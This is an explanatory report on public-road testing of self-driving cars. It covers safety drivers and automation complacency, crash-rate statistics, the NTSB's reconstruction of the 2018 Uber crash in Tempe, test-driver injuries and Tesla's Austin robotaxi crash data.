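# Testing self-driving cars on public roads: the danger to the public and the miles needed to observe rare crashes

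## How self-driving cars are tested on public roads

The software in a self-driving car combines signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the street, plans a path, and operates the steering, brakes and accelerator. Companies have tested such cars in ordinary traffic for well over a decade. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has done so since 2009. This is an unusual way to test a product because it involves nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians without asking for their consent.

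### From the simulator to the empty driving seat

Testing normally begins in a simulator. Engineers run the driving software through computer-generated traffic, where a collision hurts no one, and decide whether each version is good enough to put into a vehicle. They then drive the vehicle on a closed track to find out whether it behaves as it did in simulation, now that it has real brakes and dirty sensors. On the track they can also stage situations that would be too dangerous to stage on a street, such as a pedestrian, represented by a foam figure, coming out from behind a parked van.

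The cars are then tested on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person in the driving seat who watches the automation and can take over at once. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), who worked for Waymo, describe the job there in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. Waymo's safety drivers monitor the automation in its surroundings and stay ready to take over, but they do not navigate, plan a path or steer. The company wants to learn whether the automation handles ordinary traffic in a particular area well enough to drive without them.

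Before removing all staff from the car, some companies replace the safety driver with a safety monitor, an employee who often sits in the passenger seat and can stop the vehicle but may lack full driving controls. The car then has to steer itself away from danger. Once the monitor is removed too, the company faces decisions that are commercial as well as technical, including whether to carry paying passengers, how many cars to send out, and in which districts.

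In practice, these stages can overlap. In Phoenix, Waymo ran supervised miles (with a safety driver or safety monitor on board) and driverless miles (with neither on board; Waymo now calls them rider-only miles) during the same period. It drove 6.1 million supervised miles there in 2019, but only 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. In early 2020 the company was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5% to 10% had no one behind the wheel.

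According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to the DMV for commercial deployment. Each testing phase must cover 50,000 miles for cars and other light vehicles. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, the software and the company's operations are safe. A legal summary on Inside Global Tech adds that a company must modify its permit for any of seven changes, such as a different automation level or different days of operation, which means more miles and more documents. A company may therefore have to return to an earlier stage with a car that already operates without a driver elsewhere.

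### Levels, domains and remote helpers

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, uses SAE's definitions in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Most public confusion concerns Levels 2 and 4. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time in some circumstances, but the human driver must stay fully and continuously engaged. A Level 4 system does all the driving within certain limits and doesn't need a human ready to take over, so anyone on board is a passenger.

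A system's automation level depends on what the finished system is meant to do, so NHTSA still classes a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver as an automated driving system. The safety driver does much the same thing as a private owner using a Level 2 system, watching a machine drive and catching its mistakes, but is a trained employee rather than a customer.

A Level 4 system can drive without a human only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day its engineers designed it for. At the time of the 2020 paper, Waymo's domain in Phoenix covered roads in the East Valley with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, at all hours, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. A crash rate from those streets does not measure how safely the same car would drive on a freeway or on ice.

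A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving, started by either the person or the system. Schwall and colleagues use the word for every such switch, but under California regulations at the time, it covered only certain safety-relevant ones. Only a tiny fraction of Waymo's disengagements were related to safety, which is one reason raw counts of them are misleading.

A car with nobody on board may still get human help from a distance. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the automation cannot determine whether to wait or cross the centre line. In remote assistance, a person in an office looks at the camera images and advises the automation that it may pass, and the automation steers. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data link, so a lost connection or a half-second delay matters far more. California now requires training for both jobs. The federal crash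 data use a single code for both remote driving and remote assistance, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

### Why the road counts as the gold standard

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock call extensive testing on public roads essential because no one can define in advance all the conditions a self-driving car will meet in a city. They contrast this with air bags, which work under few enough conditions for engineers to define and recreate them in a laboratory, where they can measure inflation time at different temperatures and then crash a car. Schwall and colleagues say more cautiously that testing on public roads gives "some of the most direct measures" of performance within a given domain.

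Self-driving cars are tested on public roads partly because of their sensors. A simulator shows a stop sign as clearly as the programmer chose, but on a real street in the rain, the cameras may capture only glare, water drops and a bit of red from a sign half hidden by a branch. The software then has to decide whether a sign is there at all. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) note in *Mutual Benefit* that bad weather, obstructions and awkward viewing angles all make signs harder to detect. Sensors of every type also sometimes register objects that do not exist.

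Public roads also expose test cars to people who behave unpredictably. Goedicke and colleagues cite a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck with a broom when one of Google's test cars came upon her. They argue that no plausible simulation could have included this. But once a car has encountered such an event on the road, engineers can add it to a simulator. Waymo adds its disengagements to a library of scenarios for later software.

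People also react to the test car itself. Schwall and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the car slows for a pedestrian who is standing near a crosswalk but does not mean to cross, and another vehicle is close behind. Whether they collide depends on how quickly the driver behind notices and brakes. A road test includes that driver's actual reaction, but in a simulation engineers have to model it, and the accuracy of the result depends on the model.

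The last advantage of testing on public roads is that situations occur in their true proportions. In the miles that Schwall and colleagues reported, Waymo's cars in Phoenix had 18 actual contacts with other road users. In 14 of these, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, and in eight of those 14 the Waymo car was standing still. Being hit from behind while stationary was the most common kind of contact, but someone listing dangerous scenes to test would probably start with children running into the road.

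Even these proportions need careful interpretation, because safety drivers change them. Schwall and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if the safety drivers had not intervened, and found 29 more contacts. Fourteen of these were angled collisions, mostly at turns, compared with only one in the actual record. Presumably a safety driver can act to avoid a car turning across the lane but can do very little about one coming from behind.

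### Danger and distance

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) call real-world testing the de facto way to evaluate self-driving cars, but say it "places the public in danger". They add that because accidents are rare, it "will require billions of miles" to support claims about performance with statistics. They were arguing for their own simulation method, which gave them a reason to emphasize these problems. They cited several fatal accidents but did not measure how much danger a supervised test car adds to a street. Concas, Nurminen and colleagues (2020) also call road testing impractical and hazardous in their survey, *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles*.

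Observing rare crashes takes many miles of driving, and more miles on public roads expose the public to more danger. A safety driver reduces that danger, but the test then no longer shows what the car would have done alone. For this reason, Concas and colleagues hold that a test of a Level 4 car should leave the human out, though this exposes the public to any danger a safety driver would have prevented.

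The usual measure of how often accidents happen is a failure rate, the number of events of one kind per mile or per hour driven. Kalra and Paddock took their rates from the United States in 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads and about 2.3 million suffered reported injuries. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. If a rate is given per 100 million miles, dividing 100 million by the rate gives the miles per event, and dividing those miles by the speed gives the hours per event. Kalra and Paddock assume a speed of 25 miles per hour for a test fleet.

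| Event (United States, 2013) | Per 100 million miles | Miles per event | Hours per event at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 92 million | 3.7 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 1.3 million | 52,000 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 526,000 | 21,000 |

At human crash rates, a single car driving nonstop would need about two and a half years to reach one reported crash and more than 400 years to reach one death. A tester would need even more miles to draw a firm conclusion.

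These rates are approximate. The death rate includes motorcycles, buses and heavy trucks as well as cars. Drivers also leave many crashes unreported, and Kalra and Paddock suggest the true rates may be closer to 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. At that crash rate, there is a crash every 10,500 hours of driving, half the interval in the table.

The death rate is about the same as in 2013, although it rose and fell in between. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. The newest figure, from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), is 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but it isn't comparable to a full-year rate because rates tend to be lower in winter quarters. For example, the quarterly table in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) lists 0.99 for the first quarter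 of 2014 and 1.08 for that whole year.

California's 50,000 miles per phase is small compared with these numbers. At the human rate of reported crashes, a car would average about a tenth of a crash over that distance. Even a car that crashed five times as often would probably finish the phase without one. Meeting the mileage rule can show that a company has run its cars for a while, but the case for safety has to rest on the other evidence.

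### What the government counts

Since 2021, NHTSA has collected crash reports from companies under its Standing General Order. The Order covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because a safety driver grabbed the wheel just before it. A company must report a crash within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag went off. The five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing, but only for crashes involving automated driving systems.

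Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, and the threshold for these reports changed on 16 June 2025. Earlier versions of the Order covered almost any minor contact. Companies now report these crashes if they expect property damage above $1,000. Below that sum, they report only if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, companies no longer have to report a crash in which another driver bumps the test car, the damage stays under $1,000, and no one goes to hospital.

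There is a fair case for the new threshold, because the old one included many crashes that human drivers would not normally report. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 Level 4 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that only 22% were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to tell the police. Consumer Reports objects in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) that NHTSA cut some reports and did little about companies that underreport. A fall in the monthly count after June 2025 may reflect the new threshold rather than any change in the cars.

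The larger gap is that the Order does not require companies to report mileage. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on crashes of automated driving systems. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the Order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Adding fleet mileage would change the Order's focus and burden, and investigators can ask for mileage when they follow up a crash. That is reasonable for finding defects, but it means no one else can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. California's 2026 rules do require mileage data. Elsewhere the figures depend on what companies choose to publish, and Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers.

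## The human supervisor and the limits of taking over

A safety driver is supposed to catch the automation's mistakes before they cause crashes. How often that works depends on how much time the driver has to react and how well a person can monitor a system that is nearly always right.

### The time a takeover needs

In a takeover, the safety driver notices a hazard, judges that the automation will not handle it, moves hands and feet to the controls, and brakes or steers. The car continues as before until the driver brakes or steers.

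At 40 mph a car covers 17.9 metres every second. If an alert safety driver takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to press the brake after seeing a hazard, the car travels 27 to 45 metres in that time. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so hard braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) adds 17.9² / (2 × 7), or about 23 metres. For the car to stop in time, the safety driver therefore has to spot the hazard from 50 to 68 metres away, which is about three to four seconds of driving.

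If a safety driver who would have only just stopped in time from about 40 mph brakes one second later, the car uses up 18 of its 23 metres of braking distance before it starts to slow, and hits at about 35 mph. Lower speeds help a great deal. At 25 mph, the whole takeover takes 26 to 37 metres.

Safety drivers have difficulty judging what the automation will do. If a car travelling at 40 mph detects a pedestrian crossing ahead, it would normally brake gently, and a stop at 3 m/s² has to begin about 53 metres away from her. Before that point, the safety driver can't tell whether the car is about to brake or has not detected her. If the driver waits for the car to brake and it doesn't, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds leaves just enough distance to stop, while one of 2.5 seconds leads to an impact at over 30 mph. The driver can avoid this by braking early whenever in doubt, but then the test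 never shows what the car would have done.

A company's instructions can encourage its safety drivers to wait before taking over. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was truly imminent, and not because the automation had misclassified something. Uber also told them to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Hovering lets drivers reach the controls sooner, but it doesn't help them notice a danger or judge whether to intervene.

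Sometimes the car sounds an alert, so the supervisor doesn't have to judge when to take over. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the same car alerted its safety driver that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She might have reacted faster in an emergency. But a car at 40 mph travels 54 metres in three seconds, and in the crash the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

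### Why attention fades

Monitoring automation means watching for rare events for hours, which people do badly. Researchers call it automation complacency when a person monitors a system less than the task requires, usually because the system seldom fails. The NTSB lists evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is lower when the task is simple, and it also depends on how often the automation fails. The NTSB cites 1982 work by Davies and Parasuraman for the finding that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

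Even a conscientious safety driver can come to spend less time checking the road. After a thousand checks, each finding that the car was already doing the right thing, the driver has learned, correctly, that it usually does, and makes shorter checks because none has been needed so far.

Having too little to do can also reduce alertness, an effect called *passive fatigue*. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes a test-track experiment on it. Participants sat idle in an automated car as it drove monotonous laps at up to 50 km/h. They played the part of drivers in a Level 3 car, which drives itself but may ask the person to take over. On the second-to-last lap, a conversational agent started a two-minute dialogue and prompted them to comment on the road and its surroundings. A professional safety driver was also in the car, but only to keep the experiment safe. The researchers told participants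 not to talk to the safety driver because conversation would have confounded the fatigue measures.

Experiments on professional safety drivers are much harder to find, and results from other people may not carry over to them. Safety drivers have training and can lose their jobs for looking away, but they also watch the same automation on the same streets day after day, which should make complacency worse.

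Uber's disciplinary records show that between April 2017 and February 2018, the company looked at video from its driver-facing cameras and found 18 professional safety drivers who had broken its rule against using a phone. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber rarely checked the video unless someone had already reported a possible infraction, so the true number was probably higher. Nobody knows how many hours of video the supervisors watched, so the records can't be used to calculate how often drivers broke the rule.

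### When better automation makes a test more dangerous

Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that any case for a road test's safety must account for both the automation's expected failures and how well human supervisors actually handle them. The crash rate under supervision is *f* × *m*, where *f* is the rate at which the automation would crash if left alone and *m* is the probability that the safety driver misses the failure or responds too late.

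The values below are invented to show how the product behaves.

| Crashes if left alone (*f*) | Chance of a miss (*m*) | Remaining crashes (*f* × *m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 500,000 miles |
| 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 50% | 1 per 2,000,000 miles |

The test becomes twice as dangerous between the top two rows, even though the automation fails a tenth as often. At 1 failure per 10,000 miles, a full-time safety driver will see failures fairly regularly and has a reason to keep looking. At 1 per 100,000 miles, the driver may go months without seeing one. Eventually, as in the bottom row, the automation is good enough that it hardly matters whether anyone is watching. Testing is most dangerous in the middle of development, when a company may well feel it can relax its supervision.

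By the same arithmetic, a supervised car whose automation fails every 10,000 miles can match the human rate of one reported crash per 526,000 miles only if the safety driver misses no more than 1.9% of the failures. If the automation fails every 100,000 miles, the driver can miss up to 19%.

Research on complacency supports the claim that *m* rises as *f* falls, but this doesn't show that better automation can raise the danger. For that, *m* has to rise by a larger factor than *f* falls. If failures become ten times rarer and the safety driver becomes five times as likely to miss one, the test still gets safer. No one knows whether a real test program has ever gone through a stage like the bad middle row. Finding out would require measuring *m* at several stages of the same program.

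Waymo's Phoenix figures come closest to measuring *m*. Of the 47 actual and simulated contacts that Schwall and colleagues counted, safety drivers failed to prevent 18, or 38%. That is too high as an estimate of *m* because it includes the 14 times that another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Without those, the share is 4 in 33, or 12%, and some of the remaining four may also have been impossible for any safety driver to prevent. The contacts were also mostly light, and all came from one company at one stage of its testing. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, suggest that developers track the ratio of near misses in road testing to crashes that the operator prevented. If developers published that ratio regularly, it would show whether supervision was getting worse as the software improved.

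The product leaves out crashes caused by the takeover itself. In one of Uber's earlier incidents, the operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car instead. The product is also too low when *f* and *m* are high in the same conditions and each is averaged over all miles. Suppose a tenth of a fleet's miles are at night but half of its failures happen then, and safety drivers miss 5% of failures by day and 50% at night. Then *m* is 9.5% averaged over miles, but 27.5% averaged over failures, which is the average that matters. A company that measured its safety drivers' attention on typical stretches of road would underestimate the danger by almost a factor of three.

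The blog essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* accepts that testing on public roads puts the public at risk and considers how much risk is tolerable, comparing test cars with teenagers learning to drive under an adult's supervision. The comparison is reasonable, since society accepts imperfect drivers on the road so that they can improve. But a parent beside a learner expects mistakes and usually sees several per trip, while the safety driver of a fairly good automated car doesn't get these frequent reminders to stay alert.

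### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49. She was pushing a bicycle across a street with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, who was supervising the car, was on her second loop of an 11.2-mile test route. She had completed the route 73 times under automation, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

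NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's sensor data and the camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 44 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object; the software predicts that it will stay still |
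| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and predicts no movement, then travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle again, fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
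| about 1 | 43 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez starts to steer left |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mostly for a planned right turn at the next intersection.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software discarded her tracking history each time it changed her classification. A woman walking steadily across the road therefore appeared as a series of new objects, several of them apparently motionless. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously tracked her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered the situation.

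Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt change in braking, the software held off for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber added this delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. No alert sounded when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

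If the software had not suppressed braking for a second, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but at far less than 39 mph. She was about 22 metres ahead when the software recognised the emergency. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 *g* on that road, roughly 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, but real brakes take a moment to reach full force. Uber was relying on Vasquez to act in that second. Even an attentive person who needed 1.5 seconds to respond would have had to see Herzberg before the software recognised the danger.

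The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its automation was driving, because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brake system could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and the factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed ideal sensors, but an independent track test by Thatcham Research, using a dummy with a bicycle, also found that a standard XC90 would avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

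Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the console, once for 26.5 seconds straight, long enough to travel a third of a mile at the speed limit. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that operators used to log events, but its records showed no interaction at the time.

An alert driver could probably have stopped in time, though one with slower reactions would have had little time to spare. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash site, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have been enough. The calculation seems to subtract the car's entire stopping time from the time to impact. Since a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed, the driver actually had about 2.6 seconds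 to begin full braking. Even braking slightly too late to stop would have given Herzberg more time to walk clear.

Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber then moved the logging to the tablet and gave both jobs to the safety driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the driver and removed a layer of protection. Supervisors could view the driver-facing video, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

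The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

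The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is only partly convincing. She put the phone in the console before the drive began, and the show was already playing when she reached the public road, so her attention did not fade gradually over a long shift. The Tempe crash is better evidence of what people do when they trust the automation and expect nobody to check on them.

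The board recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from everyone who tests on public roads, and evaluate whether each tester's plan provides for adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to review testing plans before issuing permits, and asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. It also recommended that Uber finish building a formal safety management system.

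The criminal case concerned only the safety driver, Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison. ABC15 reported that under the plea agreement her offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

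### What each safeguard can prevent

The main industry guidance on supervised testing is SAE International's J3018, issued in 2015. It covers operator training and oversight, route choice, a gradual move to more complex roads, and when the person or the system should disengage the automation. The 2015 edition sets no performance criteria or test procedures, so a company could follow it without finding out how often its safety drivers miss a failure.

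Training can teach people how the automation fails and how to handle the car when it does, but it can't keep them looking at the road. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included written tests, driving tests and practice on a closed track where motorized dummies stood in for jaywalking pedestrians. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, had passed it, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. Training about complacency may help somewhat, and Uber added material on distraction after the crash.

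**Shift limits** are meant to reduce fatigue. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a break after at most 4.5 hours. It later cut time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift and required a break after 2. These limits are sensible for monotonous work, but the crash happened about 45 minutes into Vasquez's driving, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

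**Driver-facing cameras** can catch someone looking at a phone, but they only help if a person or a system acts on the images. The cameras Uber installed after the crash sound a chime when the safety driver has looked away for several seconds, and send a report to a supervisor. A chime set to sound after three seconds would have gone off about three seconds before the impact in Tempe, which might have been too late to stop the car but early enough to slow it. Reports from earlier shifts would have been more useful. Seven of Vasquez's glances in the last three minutes lasted three seconds or more, and a supervisor who had received reports like that on her previous shifts could have taken her off the road. Cameras are much less useful when a driver is looking at the road but not paying attention.

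In a two-person crew, the second person can do the logging and would notice if the safety driver used a phone. They may also spot a hazard first, but giving a warning takes time, and the driver still has to react to it. Two people can also distract each other, or each assume that the other is watching. Uber returned to two-person crews when it resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking system switched on, which can stop or slow the car for a pedestrian even if neither person is paying attention.

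A **safety monitor in the passenger seat**, which Tesla has used in its robotaxis, can use a stop control to prevent a crash if the car fails to brake for a pedestrian and the monitor notices in time. The control is little use if the car drifts towards oncoming traffic and needs to be steered away, and a sudden stop in a moving lane risks a rear-end collision. The monitor also has the same trouble staying alert as a safety driver and has fewer ways to respond.

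**Remote watchers** can check on the safety driver on board or take their place. The blog post *AV Safety with a Telepresent Driver or Remote Safety Operator* (2022) describes supervising from an operating base or from a vehicle following close behind, and warns that making this safe is not easy. Distance makes every step of a takeover harder, since the watcher sees only what the cameras show and doesn't feel the car move. At 40 mph, the car travels another 9 metres during a half-second delay on the data link. If the link fails, the car has no supervisor and must be able to stop safely by itself.

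## The recorded harm from road testing

The worst known outcome of supervised testing is Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. Most of the other recorded harm is far milder, and the test staff in the cars suffered much of it.

| Who was hurt | Safety driver or monitor on board | Nobody supervising on board |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users | Elaine Herzberg, killed by an Uber test car in 2018 | A pedestrian dragged by a Cruise car in 2023; a child hit by a Waymo car in 2026 |
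| Passengers | No injuries in Tesla's first 17 Austin crashes | A Waymo rider who alleged minor injuries after a truck hit the car from behind |
| Test staff | About two dozen Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025; at least one Tesla safety monitor in 2025 | None on board |
| Not disclosed | Two people hurt in crashes of Tesla Cybercab test cars in 2026 | One person taken to hospital after a Tesla robotaxi crash in 2026 |

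The right-hand column covers cars that a company had already judged fit to drive alone. Those crashes show what can go wrong after supervised testing, but they don't measure how dangerous that testing was.

### Injuries to test drivers

TechCrunch obtained workplace-injury records for 2024 and 2025 from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The records include about two dozen injuries to people testing cars for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The exact number is unclear because Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026) puts the total above 24, but it counts 16 among Waymo's contractors and up to eight at Zoox, which adds up to 24 at most.

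Most of the test drivers' injuries were sprains, back pain and whiplash from hard braking or sudden steering. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox drivers said cars braked for debris that wasn't there, or stopped abruptly when the automation shut down because of an internal fault.

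All of this can happen without a collision, so a driver can miss five months of work without the event entering the federal crash data. The same braking can also endanger anyone following.

The OSHA records are a poor basis for an injury rate. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* repeats TechCrunch's caution that they are incomplete, largely because OSHA's reporting rules are narrow. They also include some injuries off public roads, such as those at Waymo's service depots mentioned in Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*. Injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles in more cities, and would have risen even if the cars braked no more harshly than before.

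Waymo replied that its human operators had driven tens of millions of miles, and Zoox said the injuries were few compared with its millions of test miles. Both points are fair, but neither company gave its mileage for the two years in question. The records also stop at the end of 2025. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

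### Tesla's monitored robotaxis in Austin

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using Model Y cars with a safety monitor on board. It reported 17 crashes there from July 2025 to March 2026. Tesla blacked out its description of every crash as confidential business information until May 2026, when it released them. No other company reporting automated-driving crashes had blacked out all its descriptions.

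In *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, Alvarez (2026) sorts the 17 crashes by cause. In eight, somebody else ran into the Tesla, usually while it was standing still. In seven, the Tesla was driving itself when it made contact with something: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, an electrical pole, two curbs and a dog. In the other two, a remote operator was driving. The average speed was 5.9 mph.

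Two of the crashes caused injuries, both minor. In one, a car was creeping forward at 2 mph in a turning lane when an SUV hit it from behind, and the safety monitor later reported pain and sought medical attention. Tesla didn't add the hospital visit to its report until five months later, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). The other injury happened while a remote operator was driving a car with no passengers on board, so the person hurt was presumably also the safety monitor.

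That crash happened in July 2025, after the monitor asked for help because the car would not move. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In both cases, the remote operator was steering by camera images while an employee in the car could see the obstacle directly.

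Tesla has since reported three more crashes of this kind, bringing the total to five, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which cites the electric-car site Electrek. A remote operator hit a hidden tree stump in Houston in May 2026, and in August others hit a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin. All three crashes happened at 2 mph or less. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) remarks that every remote intervention to appear in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports only cover collisions. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators take over, so five crashes could mean that they crash often or that they drive a lot.

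### Whether the robotaxis crash more often than people

In early 2026, several outlets reported that Tesla's monitored robotaxis crashed far more often than human drivers. The claim began with Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, which counted nine crashes from July to November 2025 and took a total of about 500,000 miles from a chart in Tesla's earnings report, or one crash per 55,000 miles. Electrek compared this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, a ninefold difference, and with a rougher estimate of one per 200,000 miles that includes unreported crashes.

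The mileage is uncertain. Fortune (2026) later reported that the fleet had driven about 700,000 paid miles through November. If that total covers only paid trips, the crash count includes driving that the mileage leaves out, because at least five of the nine crashes happened with no passenger on board. The true distance would then be longer and the crash rate lower.

Nine crashes is also a small count. An exact Poisson interval gives the range of long-run averages compatible with a count of rare, independent events. For nine crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.1 to 17.1. Dividing the miles driven by those two numbers gives the range for the average distance between crashes.

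| Crashes counted | Miles assumed | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 500,000 | 56,000 | 29,000 to 122,000 |
| All nine | 700,000 | 78,000 | 41,000 to 170,000 |
| The two with an injury | 500,000 | 250,000 | 69,000 to 2.1 million |
| The two with an injury | 700,000 | 350,000 | 97,000 to 2.9 million |

The choice of which crashes to count matters more than the mileage. In one of the nine, a pedicab clipped a mirror as it rode past a stopped car, and another involved a dog that ran away afterwards. Few drivers would call the police about either, so it makes no sense to compare all nine with police-reported human crashes. The two injury crashes are the most likely to have been reported to the police. Two of nine is also the share to expect if Tesla's crashes resembled the Level 4 crashes that Teoh and colleagues assessed, 22% of which they judged serious enough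 to report. The interval for those two crashes easily includes the human figure of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles.

In five of the nine crashes, someone else ran into the Tesla. These crashes belong in the comparison because human crash rates also include drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. Removing them from only the robotaxi's count would bias the comparison in the robotaxi's favor. Of the other four, two happened when the automation hit the chain and the trailer hitch, one when the remote operator hit the fence, and one involved a dog that ran into the road.

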